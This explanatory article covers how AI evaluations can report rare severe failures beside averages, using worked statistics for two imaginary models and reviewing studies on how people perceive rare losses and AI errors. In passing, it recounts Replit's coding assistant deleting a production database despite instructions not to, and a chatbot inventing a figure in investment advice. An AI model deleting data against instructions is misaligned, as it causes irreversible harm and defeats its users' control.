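# How to report rare severe failures alongside average performance in AI evaluations

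## What do an average and a standard deviation leave out?

The usual summary of an AI evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves, is an average score, sometimes with an error bar that shows how precisely the test measured that average. Neither figure shows how bad the worst results were. Two models can even have the same average and the same standard deviation, the most common measure of how widely results vary, when one of them occasionally fails very badly and the other never does.

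### Runs, scores and evaluations

An evaluation consists of test items, such as exam questions, programming problems, or requests that a well-behaved model should refuse. A run is one attempt by a model at one item and yields one score or outcome. Because language models generate answers partly at random, runs of the same item can end differently, so evaluators often run each item several times. Terms vary between publications. In *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a single attempt a "trial" and uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations.

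The same guide separates capability evaluations, which measure performance on tasks, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Capability results are usually scores where higher is better, such as 90 out of 100 on an exam. Safety results are often already rates of unwanted behaviour. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Their compliance measure is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of a list of rules, such as a ban on destructive operations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular query. Small probabilities matter because people query language models billions of times a day. At one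 harmful answer per ten million queries, a billion queries produce about a hundred harmful answers.

A violation rate is itself an average, taken over runs scored 1 if the model broke a rule and 0 if it did not. Trivial and grave violations then count the same unless the evaluator also grades severity. Rabanser and colleagues weight low, medium and high severity as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and their combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of the violations. Even so, an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks both score 0.99, so a reader needs the two components as well as the combined score. Similarly, the team leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic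 harm in the remaining 1%.

### Two models with the same average and the same standard deviation

Take two imaginary models and a test that scores each run from 0 to 100. Model A scores 91 in 98% of its runs and 41 in the other 2%. Model B scores 83 in half its runs and 97 in the other half. The average is the sum of the scores divided by the number of runs, which comes to the same as weighting each score by its share of the runs:

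- Model A: 0.98 × 91 + 0.02 × 41 = 89.18 + 0.82 = 90
- Model B: 0.5 × 83 + 0.5 × 97 = 41.5 + 48.5 = 90

The standard deviation measures how far individual results typically lie from their average. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average of the results' squared distances from their average. Model A usually scores 1 point above its average and occasionally 49 points below it, while Model B always scores 7 points away from its average.

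- Model A: √(0.98 × 1² + 0.02 × 49²) = √(0.98 + 48.02) = √49 = 7
- Model B: √(0.5 × 7² + 0.5 × 7²) = √49 = 7

Nearly all of A's variance, 48.02 out of 49, comes from 2% of its runs. The word "typically" doesn't suit A, since none of its runs is close to 7 points from the average.

The standard error, unlike the standard deviation, measures how far the average would typically vary if evaluators repeated the whole test. For independent runs it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so 400 runs give 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35 for both models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises evaluators to report the standard error beside every average. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the average gives a 95% confidence interval. If evaluators repeated the test many times and computed this interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain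 the true average. For both A and B the interval runs from 89.3 to 90.7, a range in which neither model ever scores.

Quadruple the number of runs and the standard error halves, while the standard deviation stays at 7. (These are the values for the models' true behaviour. A real sample of 400 runs from A contains eight scores of 41 on average, but with five of them the standard deviation comes out at 5.6 and with eleven at 8.2, so A's error bar would shift somewhat from test to test.)

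Authors draw both quantities as the same kind of bar, so the author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks them to state which one they mean. It also warns against symmetric bars that reach impossible values when the results are asymmetric. Model A's results are asymmetric, and a bar of two standard deviations on either side of its average runs from 76 to 104, which extends past the top of the scale but stops well above 41.

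Skewness is a measure of that asymmetry, and it is negative when a few results lie far below the rest. The calculation averages the cubes of the distances, which keep their plus or minus sign, and divides by the cube of the standard deviation:

- Model A: (0.98 × 1³ − 0.02 × 49³) ÷ 7³ = (0.98 − 2,352.98) ÷ 343 ≈ −6.9
- Model B: (0.5 × 7³ − 0.5 × 7³) ÷ 7³ = 0

So skewness separates the two models, but it is a weak guide to danger because it does not depend on the size of the drop. A model that scored 91 in 98% of runs and 90 in the other 2% would also have a skewness of −6.9, though a one-point drop is no cause for concern.

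Many evaluations record only whether each run passed or failed. The average then determines the standard deviation of a single run's score. Miller's formula for such scores implies that it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. Every model that passes 90% of its runs therefore has a standard deviation of 0.3, whatever its failures are. Rabanser and colleagues similarly complain that an agent's success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files.

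### The reference point decides which model looks worse

Whether model A or model B is worse depends on the reference point, the level below which someone counts a result as a loss or a failure. The loss probability is the probability that a result falls below the reference point by any amount.

| Reference point | Share of A's runs below it | Share of B's runs below it |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 100% | 50% |
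| 85 | 2% | 50% |
| 50 | 2% | 0% |

An editor who sends back every draft that scores below 85 would return half of B's drafts and one in fifty of A's. Now suppose that a score below 50 stands for an accident like the one Rabanser and colleagues recount, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A would have such an accident in one run out of fifty, and B would never have one. A also looks worse than B at a threshold of 95, but the reason is harmless. A never scores above 91, while half of B's runs score 97.

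Loss probability also leaves out how far a score falls below the mark. If the mark is 85, a score of 84 counts the same as a score of 41. Severe failures are a narrower category, limited to results at or beyond a stated level of harm, or at or below a stated very low score. If that score is 50, A's severe-failure rate is 2 per 100 runs and B's is zero. The rate needs a stated denominator because it can differ between runs and jobs. If a user's job takes ten runs and failures are independent, a rate of 2 per 100 runs means that about 18 per 100 jobs will have at least one severe failure.

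The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to choose statistics that fit their purpose, using mean accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. Worst-case statistics include percentiles and expected shortfall, which is the average over a stated share of the worst results, such as the worst 5% of all results.

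A and B show how much an average and a standard deviation can leave out, but not how often real models differ that sharply. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three language models grade the harm in eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same average risk score, 0.46 and 0.45 (higher is worse). Over the worst 5% of prompts, their averages were 3.50 and 3.78. The model with the slightly better average thus had the worse tail, but only by about 8%, a much smaller difference than between A and B. Abhishek and colleagues claim in their abstract that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in tail exposure, but no pair in their main results table comes close to that. They also stress that the scores are not probabilities of real harm.

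### Three meanings of "spread"

A reported figure for spread may describe differences between test items, differences between repeated runs of one item, or uncertainty about the average.

Suppose the test has 400 items, and A always scores 41 on the same eight and 91 on the other 392. All the spread is then between items. Suppose instead that each time A attempts any item, it has a 2% chance of scoring 41 and scores 91 otherwise. All the spread is then between repeated runs of the same item. A single pass through the test would look much the same in both cases, with about eight low scores and an average near 90. But the difference matters a great deal to people who depend on the model. If A has eight fixed weak spots, a developer can look for what those items have in common, but a user who repeats a failed request gets a second failure. If the failures are random, a second attempt nearly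 always works, but any request can fail.

Miller splits the variance of a score this way, into the variance of the items' long-run averages and the average variance within an item. In one of his examples, the items are pass-or-fail and the model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the variance within items is 1/6, so two thirds of the total comes from the model's inconsistency on individual items. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the same split to agents and reports the intraclass correlation, the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. This would be 1 if model A had fixed weak spots and 0 if its failures were random.

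NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of puzzles, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. Those averages don't show how the results varied. On the table puzzles, results varied less between runs of the same question, and more between questions, than they did on the logic puzzles.

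Uncertainty about the average depends on the test as much as on the model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no run-to-run variation. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each model always gives the same answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Another equally good set of 100 questions would typically shift a model's count by about 5, so the gap of 2 is no evidence that one model is better. Rerunning the original questions would never reveal this uncertainty, because the answers would not change.

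For the same reason, "400 runs" is an incomplete description. The standard error is 0.35 if the runs are 400 different items with one attempt each. If the evaluators instead run 80 items five times each, the standard error is still 0.35 provided A's failures are random. If A has fixed weak spots, the repeats add no information, and the standard error rises to 7 ÷ √80, or about 0.78. The 0.78 applies to what NIST calls generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy concerns only the 80 items, so it would have no uncertainty left, because every repeat gives identical scores. Treating similar items as independent can also understate the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, compared with 0.44 if all questions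 were assumed independent.

Repeated runs make the average more precise when a model is inconsistent, and Miller recommends them for that purpose, with each item's average used as its score in further analysis. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, also averages an item's repeated runs by default before computing most statistics, according to *Scoring Metrics* in its manual, although evaluators can choose another rule or keep the raw scores. This default can hide rare severe failures. If A fails at random and each item is run five times, an item with one score of 41 and four of 91 enters the analysis as 81. The standard deviation across items drops from 7 to about 3.1, and a count of items below 50 will almost certainly be zero, even though A still fails severely in 2 of every 100 runs.

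## Do readers see rare severe failures as riskier than ordinary spread?

Readers may not see rare severe failures as riskier than ordinary spread, and in some cases may see them as less risky. A brief search found no experiment in which people compared AI models whose scores had the same average and standard deviation but very different worst results. The closest evidence is a large international experiment in which people rated investments with occasional large losses as less risky than investments with the same average and standard deviation but smaller, more frequent losses. How often an investment lost money predicted their ratings better than the size of its worst loss did.

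### Experiments on AI errors

Experiments on AI errors often vary how frequently a system fails but not how severely. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, for example, 577 participants worked with a generative AI that made errors at a rate of 10%, 30% or 50% when drawing diagrams. Those who observed more errors used it less. The design could not show whether participants would have preferred one serious error to several trivial ones.

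Research on forecasts comes closer to answering this question. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*) found that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. A forecast that is off by 2 seems clearly worse than a perfect one, but a miss of 12 seems only a little worse than a miss of 10. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from the researchers' own business school, Chicago Booth, reports that when some participants chose between two forecasting models with the same average performance, they preferred the one that was more often exactly or almost exactly right, even though it also made bad misses more often.

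Dietvorst (2025) followed this up with 16 studies in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*. He describes people as penalising an error of size e by e raised to a power between 0 and 1. If the power is ½, an error of 4 carries a penalty of 2 and an error of 16 carries a penalty of 4. One error of 16 is then no worse than two errors of 4, although the total error is twice as large. Developers more often fit statistical models by minimising squared errors, which penalises large errors more than proportionally. One error of 16 then counts 256, and two errors of 4 count 32 together.

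In one of Dietvorst's studies, participants saw how many spotted petals 35 flowers had and predicted the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2, the middle value was 4 and the most common value was 5. About 68% made a prediction within half a petal of 5, which gave them the best chance of being exactly right but exposed them to larger misses. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the cause, because in the two studies that included a short numeracy test, people with higher scores were more likely to predict the most common value. Dietvorst also reports that people preferred predictive models built to make the same trade-off, even with money at stake.

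So people who judge forecasts give large errors less weight than their size suggests. But the two forecasting models in the choice experiment differed in spread as well as in their worst misses, so the result doesn't establish how people would compare models A and B from the previous section. The best evidence on distributions with equal averages and standard deviations comes from finance.

### Nine investments with the same average return

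Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *What drives risk perception?*, surveyed 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 laypeople in nine countries. Each participant saw nine histograms, each summarising 200 simulated annual returns of an imaginary investment. The average return was always 6%, which was stated in the instructions. Participants rated each investment from 1 to 7 on how risky it seemed and how likely they would be to invest in it. Their pay did not depend on their answers, because questions about personal perception have no correct answer.

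The histograms differed in three properties:

- The standard deviation was 16% or 32%.
- The skewness was −1 (a few returns far below the rest), 0 (symmetric) or +1 (a few returns far above the rest).
- The kurtosis was 3.0 or 10.8.

Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the results' distances from their mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. It equals 3 for a bell curve. A higher value means that the distribution is fat-tailed, with more of the variance coming from a few extreme results while most results lie close to the mean. The three properties could be combined into twelve histograms, but the team left out the three with both high standard deviation and high kurtosis because their shapes looked artificial.

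The table shows how much the average rating changes, in points on the 7-point scale, when one property changes and the others stay fixed (standard deviation 16%, skewness 0, kurtosis 3.0).

| Change in the histogram | Perceived risk, professionals | Perceived risk, laypeople | Willingness to invest, professionals | Willingness to invest, laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 32% instead of 16% | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.35 | −0.26 |
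| Skewness −1 instead of 0 | −0.26 | −0.23 | +0.42 | +0.36 |
| Skewness +1 instead of 0 | +0.42 | +0.35 | −0.40 | −0.34 |
| Kurtosis 10.8 instead of 3.0 | −0.04 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.17 |

Doubling the standard deviation had no statistically significant effect on perceived risk, although it made people less willing to invest. Negative skewness, the pattern with rare large losses, lowered perceived risk, while positive skewness raised it. Second-hand summaries sometimes reverse this result. According to one sentence in the paper, people were more willing to invest when returns were positively skewed, but the paper's regression table shows the opposite. The table also fits the finding that people were less willing to invest in what they considered riskier.

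The frequency of losses may explain this result. If the average is fixed and a few returns are very low, the remaining returns must be higher, so fewer of them fall below zero. For distributions that match the stated figures exactly, with a standard deviation of 16%, the probability of a loss is about 30% with a skewness of −1, 35% with a skewness of 0 and 49% with a skewness of +1. (The share of losses among the 200 simulated returns in each histogram may differ from this by a few percentage points.) The worst possible loss is about 42% for the negatively skewed distribution but only about 10% for the positively skewed one, which people rated as riskier.

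Holzmeister and colleagues then compared nine single-number measures of risk, including the maximum loss, the expected loss and value at risk, which is the loss exceeded in only a stated share of cases, such as 5%. Loss probability was the best predictor. It explained 84.8% of the variation in professionals' average risk ratings and 78.7% in laypeople's. For willingness to invest, it explained 98.0% of the variation among professionals and 96.5% among laypeople. Skewness made no significant further difference once the team controlled for loss probability.

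Those percentages are less impressive than they look because they describe how well a line fits nine averages, one for each histogram, and the team chose among nine measures in what it calls an exploratory analysis. Individual ratings varied far more. Standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis together accounted for only 4.8% of the variation in professionals' individual ratings and 3.5% in laypeople's. Loss probability also cannot fully explain perceived risk. For a symmetric distribution, doubling the standard deviation from 16% to 32% raises the loss probability from about 35% to 43%, yet the risk ratings hardly changed.

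It is also unclear what participants noticed, because they had no printed loss probabilities and had to judge the histogram bars by eye. One return out of 200 makes a bar only 0.5% high, so a rare loss is easy to overlook. The team acknowledges that its results depend on people's ability to see differences between the histograms, and that the experiment cannot establish which feature they were responding to.

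### A larger rare loss or frequent small ones

A more direct test is to offer people two gambles in which the loss probability favours one and everything else favours the other. Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, built such pairs and called the gambles LOW and HIGH, after their loss probabilities. Each has four equally likely outcomes. In the main task of his first experiment, the amounts in euros were:

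- LOW: −45.00, +0.50, +1.00, +52.00
- HIGH: −40.00, −1.00, −0.50, +56.00

LOW loses money in one case out of four and HIGH in three out of four, but two of HIGH's losses are tiny. HIGH has a higher average (3.63 against 2.13), a slightly smaller standard deviation (34.2 against 34.3, which the paper labels variances), a better worst outcome and a better best outcome. Even so, 68.8% of the 141 participants chose LOW. The sums were not trivial for students, since participants started with 50 euros and the −45 outcome would have taken nearly all of it. Zeisberger paid one in twenty of them in real money.

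Zeisberger used two further tasks to test whether the loss probability explained the preference for LOW. In one, he shifted the small amounts slightly so that both gambles lost money in three cases out of four, and the share choosing LOW fell to 41.8%. In the other, he shifted them so that both lost money in only one case out of four, and 51.1% chose LOW. The preference for LOW thus disappeared when LOW no longer had the lower loss probability, although its large loss was still 45 euros, compared with 40 for the other gamble.

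Zeisberger then repeated the comparison with different tasks and slightly different amounts. In the second experiment, the worst outcome was a loss of 1.30 euros for LOW and 0.80 euros for HIGH. In the fifth, it was a loss of 13% for LOW and 8% for HIGH.

| Experiment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One choice, outcomes known | 68.8% chose LOW |
| 2 | 50 choices, outcomes known | LOW in 74.3% of the first ten choices and 72.9% of the last ten |
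| 3 | 50 choices, outcomes learned from experience | LOW in 53.0% of the first ten choices and 61.8% of the last ten |
| 4 | Dividing money between both over 25 rounds, outcomes learned from experience | 49.6% of the money in LOW in round 1 and 55.4% in the last ten rounds |
| 5 | Investing in only one of them over 25 rounds, outcomes known | In the last ten rounds, people with LOW invested 67.8% of their money and people with HIGH 38.5% |
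| 6 | As in experiment 5, but outcomes learned from experience | In the last ten rounds, 44.3% with LOW and 26.8% with HIGH |

The results are strongest where people knew the outcomes in advance. In experiments 3 and 4, the shift toward LOW over the last ten rounds falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. In experiment 5, each participant saw only one of the gambles, as the reader of a report on a single model would, and LOW still attracted far more money.

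People may prefer LOW partly because they misjudge the averages. A week after experiment 5, Zeisberger asked participants how much money they would have ended up with if they had started with 20 Swiss francs and invested everything in all 25 rounds. The median answer was 24.5 francs for LOW, where the correct answer is 22.0, and 23.0 francs for HIGH, where the correct answer is 29.9. But people still invested more in LOW (61.2%) than in HIGH (40.9%) when Zeisberger repeated the experiment and showed them a graph of the outcomes, the average return and the standard deviation.

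### A jump at the reference point

Economists usually explain a dislike of losses with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of choice, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily. With the usual estimates, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x counts as −2.25 × x^0.88. This function is steeper for losses than for gains but has no jump at zero, so a very small loss is only slightly worse than a very small gain.

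For that reason, prospect theory predicts that people will prefer HIGH. On the theory's value scale, HIGH's two small losses are together about 5.0 units worse than LOW's two small gains. But HIGH's loss of 40 is about 6.3 units better than LOW's loss of 45, and its gain of 56 is about 2.2 units better than LOW's gain of 52. In total, HIGH is better by 3.5 units, or about 0.9 after weighting each outcome by its probability of one quarter. Zeisberger's full calculation, which also adjusts the probabilities as prospect theory requires, gives HIGH the higher value too.

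Zeisberger proposes a jump at the reference point instead of a kink. He takes the formula from Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*. In plain notation, the value of a gamble is

Σ pᵢ × v(xᵢ) + a × P(success) − b × P(failure)

The first part adds up the value v of each outcome, weighted by its probability. The other two parts add to the gamble's value based on the overall probability of ending above the reference point and subtract from it based on the overall probability of ending below, regardless of how far above or below. If a result moves from just above the reference point to just below it, the gamble's value falls by a + b times the probability of that result. LOW succeeds in 75% of cases and HIGH in 25%, so these two parts favour LOW by half of a + b. They outweigh HIGH's advantage of 0.9 once a + b exceeds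 about 1.75, on a scale where a gain of 1 euro is worth 1.

Prospect theory can also produce a preference for LOW if the value of money flattens out much faster than most studies estimate, with a power of about 0.6 instead of 0.88. The second task counts against this explanation, because with a power of 0.6 people should still have preferred LOW when both gambles lost money in three cases out of four, but most chose HIGH. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because as the power approaches zero, prospect theory also produces a jump between losses and gains, where every loss feels equally bad and every gain equally good.

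Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, ran two experiments designed to detect the jump at zero, but found no support for it with either simple or complex gambles. Their overall results fit ordinary prospect theory, though they would also fit a population in which people have different reference points. Two of the three researchers had proposed the 2008 formula, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of the formula's opponents. Zeisberger also mentions an earlier study he did with colleagues that supported prospect theory more than an aversion to loss probability, although it dealt mainly with how often people receive feedback and can change their investment.

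Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Zeisberger reports that Diecidue and colleagues measured certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a gamble. People must think about how much money is at stake to name such an amount, but they can choose between two gambles using a shortcut, such as counting the losing outcomes. Ranking two AI models from a chart is probably more like choosing between gambles, but nobody seems to have tested that.

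### How far the results carry over to AI evaluations

The main reason to apply these results to AI is that they recur in different settings. Patterns of risk perception were similar in all nine countries. Professionals learn to measure risk by standard deviation, yet their average risk ratings differed significantly from laypeople's for only one of the nine histograms. Statistical training alone may therefore not lead readers of an AI evaluation to look at the worst results. In Dietvorst's experiments, people discounted the size of large errors when judging predictions, as they do when judging money.

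The effect of skewness itself carries over least. Holzmeister and colleagues found it only in histograms with a kurtosis of 3.0. At a kurtosis of 10.8, negative skewness changed professionals' risk ratings by +0.02 and positive skewness by −0.04, neither significantly different from zero. They attribute this, too, to loss probability. Fat-tailed distributions have more results close to the average, which here is above zero, so skewness has less effect on how many results fall below zero.

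Rare severe failures belong with the fat-tailed cases. The kurtosis of any distribution is at least the square of its skewness plus 1. Model A's skewness is −6.9, so its kurtosis cannot be below 48. Its kurtosis is exactly at this minimum, which is more than four times the highest value in the experiment. The negative skew of A's scores therefore doesn't justify concluding that people will think A is safe, and any prediction about A has to rest on loss probability.

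The failures that matter in AI are also much rarer than the losses in either study. Zeisberger gave every outcome a 25% probability to avoid the question of whether people overweight or underweight rare events. In a distribution with Holzmeister and colleagues' figures for negative skewness, about 6% of returns lie more than two standard deviations below the average. Model A fails severely in 2% of its runs, and developers may worry about one harmful answer in millions. People may treat such small probabilities as zero, or they may be more alarmed than the probabilities warrant.

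Evaluation scores also lack the obvious reference point that investment returns have at zero, where gains turn into losses. The axis in Holzmeister and colleagues' histograms ran from −100% to +100%, but a score of 85 out of 100 is a gain or a loss only once someone sets a reference point. An article from Chicago Booth suggests that people bring their own. In one study it describes, participants who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Such goals differ between people, and Diecidue and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for finding no common jump at zero.

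Safety tests and pass-or-fail tests do have a natural cutoff for what counts as a loss, which is breaking a rule in the first and failing in the second. But two models with the same average on such a test also have the same probability of loss. The finance results predict that readers will then overlook differences in how serious the failures are, unless the report grades them by severity.

The harm may also fall on someone else. In Holzmeister and colleagues' survey nobody could lose money, and in Zeisberger's experiments people could lose only money that he had given them. An investor can offset a loss in one year with gains in others, but a patient who receives dangerous advice from a model gets nothing back from its good advice to other patients. People may well be stricter about such failures. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025),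 participants rated AI systems that look for people on railway tracks. Perfect detection received an average rating of 95, but ratings were only around 70 when the AI missed people, even if those people were barely visible. However, the experiment did not ask participants to weigh a rare fatal miss against frequent harmless errors.

Readers may also start with expectations about AI that they don't have about investments. *To Err is (Not) Human* proposes that consumers believe an AI's errors are as likely to be severe as slight. It argues that they therefore expect severe errors more from an AI than from a person and are reluctant to adopt AI. Someone who holds this belief might suspect severe failures behind any average score, for model B as much as for model A. This would make them more cautious about AI in general, but it would not help them identify the model that actually fails severely.

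### What the results predict for models A and B

Model A scores 91 in 98% of its runs and 41 in the other 2%, while model B scores 83 or 97 equally often. Both average 90, so if each extra point of score is worth the same amount, the first part of Diecidue and van de Ven's formula is the same for both. The comparison then depends only on how often each model falls below the reader's mark.

For a reader who considers any score below 85 a failure, A fails in 2% of runs and B in 50%. This gap of 48 percentage points is close to the 50 between LOW and HIGH, so it is within the range that Zeisberger tested. Aversion to loss probability predicts that this reader will see A as the safer model, even though only A ever scores 41. The size of the failures, which miss the mark by 44 points for A and 2 for B, doesn't affect the prediction.

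With a mark of 50, B never fails and A fails in 2% of runs, so the reader should now prefer B. But the gap has shrunk to 2 percentage points, and the same formula predicts a preference only one twenty-fourth as strong. None of the finance experiments tested such a small difference. Even a reader who uses the right mark may treat the two models as nearly equal, unless the failure's severity or rarity changes how much weight they give it.

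Dietvorst's account leads to a different ranking, because its reference point is perfection. If people measure errors as distances from 100 and penalise them by their square roots, the average penalties are:

- Model A: 0.98 × √9 + 0.02 × √59 ≈ 2.94 + 0.15 = 3.09
- Model B: 0.5 × √17 + 0.5 × √3 ≈ 2.06 + 0.87 = 2.93

B has the lower penalty and should be the more popular model because it often scores 97, which is close to perfect. A's severe failures account for about 12% of its total error but only 5% of its total penalty.

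The two accounts therefore make different predictions about which model a reader with a mark of 85 would prefer, and an experiment with these two models could test which prediction is right. Both accounts predict that the reader pays too little attention to the score of 41.

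## How do people weigh a small chance of failure?

How people weigh a small chance of failure depends largely on how they learn about it. In experiments with gambles, people tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when they read its probability, but less weight, and sometimes too little, when they learn about the gamble by trying it. Someone who reads a model's failure rate and someone who has only used the model may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same risk. AI users also often fail to recognise errors, so they can't learn from them.

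### Stated probabilities

Prospect theory, the model of choice described in the previous section, deals with probabilities as well as gains and losses. It assumes that people act as if each stated probability p were a different number, the decision weight w(p). Zeisberger uses the formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) controls the distortion. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Researchers usually estimate that γ is below 1, which means small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

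Model A from the first section scores 41 in 2% of its runs. If a reader treats that score as a loss, the weight of the 2% chance is:

- 0.02^0.69 ≈ 0.067
- 0.98^0.69 ≈ 0.986
- w(0.02) ≈ 0.067 ÷ (0.067 + 0.986)^(1/0.69) ≈ 0.067 ÷ 1.078 ≈ 0.062

The 2% chance thus counts as if it were about 6%, while a 50% chance of a loss counts as about 45%. The weight describes only how much an outcome matters in a choice, so a reader can overweight the 2% chance while remembering and believing the figure.

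Such weighting would make readers more sensitive to A's severe failures than the previous section's calculation implied. In that calculation, the models' failure rates differed by 2 percentage points in B's favor at a mark of 50 and by 48 points in A's favor at a mark of 85, so the preference for B was one twenty-fourth as strong as the preference for A. If readers weight the failure rates with the formula, the differences become about 6 and 39 points, and the preference for B is about one sixth as strong as the preference for A.

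The size of the effect varies between people. Zeisberger also checked his predictions against parameters that he and his colleagues had estimated for 73 people in an earlier study. The median γ for losses was 0.76, which gives a 2% chance a weight of about 5%.

The formula works poorly for very small probabilities. It turns a risk of 1 in 10 million into one of about 1 in 68,000, nearly 150 times as large. Because it always inflates small probabilities, it cannot describe a reader who treats a risk of 1 in 10 million as effectively zero.

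### Learning from experience

Psychologists distinguish decisions from description, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities in advance, from decisions from experience, where people have only the outcomes they have seen so far. According to Zeisberger's summary of this research, which includes a 2004 study by Hertwig and colleagues, people who learn from experience overweight rare events less, or even underweight them. This difference is called the description-experience gap.

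Part of the gap is sampling error, since a small sample often contains too few rare events or none. Suppose that 100 people each use model A for 20 runs, and that its failures occur at random. On average, 67 of them will see no severe failure, 27 will see one and 6 will see two or more. The average of their observed failure rates is 2%, the model's true rate, but most users will have observed a rate of 0%, and those who saw one failure will have observed 5%. Two thirds of the group would therefore underestimate the risk even if they remembered every run and weighed it correctly.

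The imbalance grows as failures become rarer. If the model fails severely in 1 of every 500 runs, about 96 out of 100 people will see no failure in 20 runs, and about 82 will see none in 100 runs. These figures assume every run carries the same risk. If a model instead fails only on a few kinds of request, a person who never makes those requests could use it for years without a severe failure.

Sampling error does not explain the whole gap. Zeisberger cites research in which part of the gap remained after researchers accounted for differences between the samples people saw and the true probabilities. He also notes that people who learn from experience tend to choose the option that more often gives the better outcome, or the one they remember as losing less often. This resembles the aversion to loss probability in his own experiments.

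The gap suggests that a published failure rate is most useful to people who already use the model and have had no trouble with it. The same figure could make a newcomer more worried than the risk justifies. However, most experiments on decisions from experience use simple money gambles, where participants see at once whether they won or lost, while AI users often can't be sure whether the model has failed.

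### Errors that users do not notice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn an assistant's accuracy from conversation. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how much participants followed its advice in the fifth.

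Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a model's advice 67% of the time if it had previously been helpful and 21% of the time if it had been unhelpful. Participants without this feedback followed the helpful model's advice 38% of the time and the unhelpful model's 48% of the time, and the team concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Trust was high from the start and fell only when participants had evidence of mistakes.

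Even with feedback, participants learned to recognize only large differences in accuracy after four conversations. In the first experiment, with 123 students, a model that had always been right raised participants' confidence in its answers significantly more than one that had been right half the time, but participants were not significantly more likely to adopt its answer. The model that had been right half the time did not do significantly better on either measure than one that had always been wrong. Each group had only about 40 people, so a larger study might detect these differences. But if people struggle to tell 100% accuracy from 50% after four conversations, they are very unlikely to tell 100% from 98%.

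Jones and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people find hard. In a preliminary test, students answered only 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing, so participants could rarely catch a wrong argument by themselves. The experiment is therefore more informative about severe failures that users may never notice, such as a model confidently giving a patient dangerous advice, than about those they would soon notice, such as a coding assistant deleting a database.

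Users can also discover an error late. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports an interview with a medical student with good technical skills who had asked a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot invented a key figure, and he realised this only after a long exchange.

Telling people how accurate an AI is can correct overconfidence even when using the AI does not. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to detect lies and could switch to an AI's guess. When they did not know the AI's accuracy, they overestimated the low-quality and medium-quality versions but judged the high-quality version about right. Participants who learned that the accuracy was lower than people had expected relied on the AI less. The experiment dealt with overall accuracy, so it does not show whether reporting rare severe failures would have the same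 effect.

### Different ways to write the same rate

A reader who focuses on the number of failures and overlooks the total will find "20 in 10,000" more worrying than "1 in 500", though both mean 0.2%. Psychologists call this denominator neglect. The weighting formula doesn't capture this effect because it depends only on the probability, so it gives all three wordings the same weight, about 1.3%.

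The table shows three failure rates in four forms. The words in the last column come from the European Union's convention for side effects in medicine leaflets, applied here to runs instead of patients.

| Percentage | "1 in" form | Per 10,000 runs | Word for a side effect this frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 50 | 200 | Common |
| 0.2% | 1 in 500 | 20 | Uncommon |
| 0.00001% | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | Very rare |

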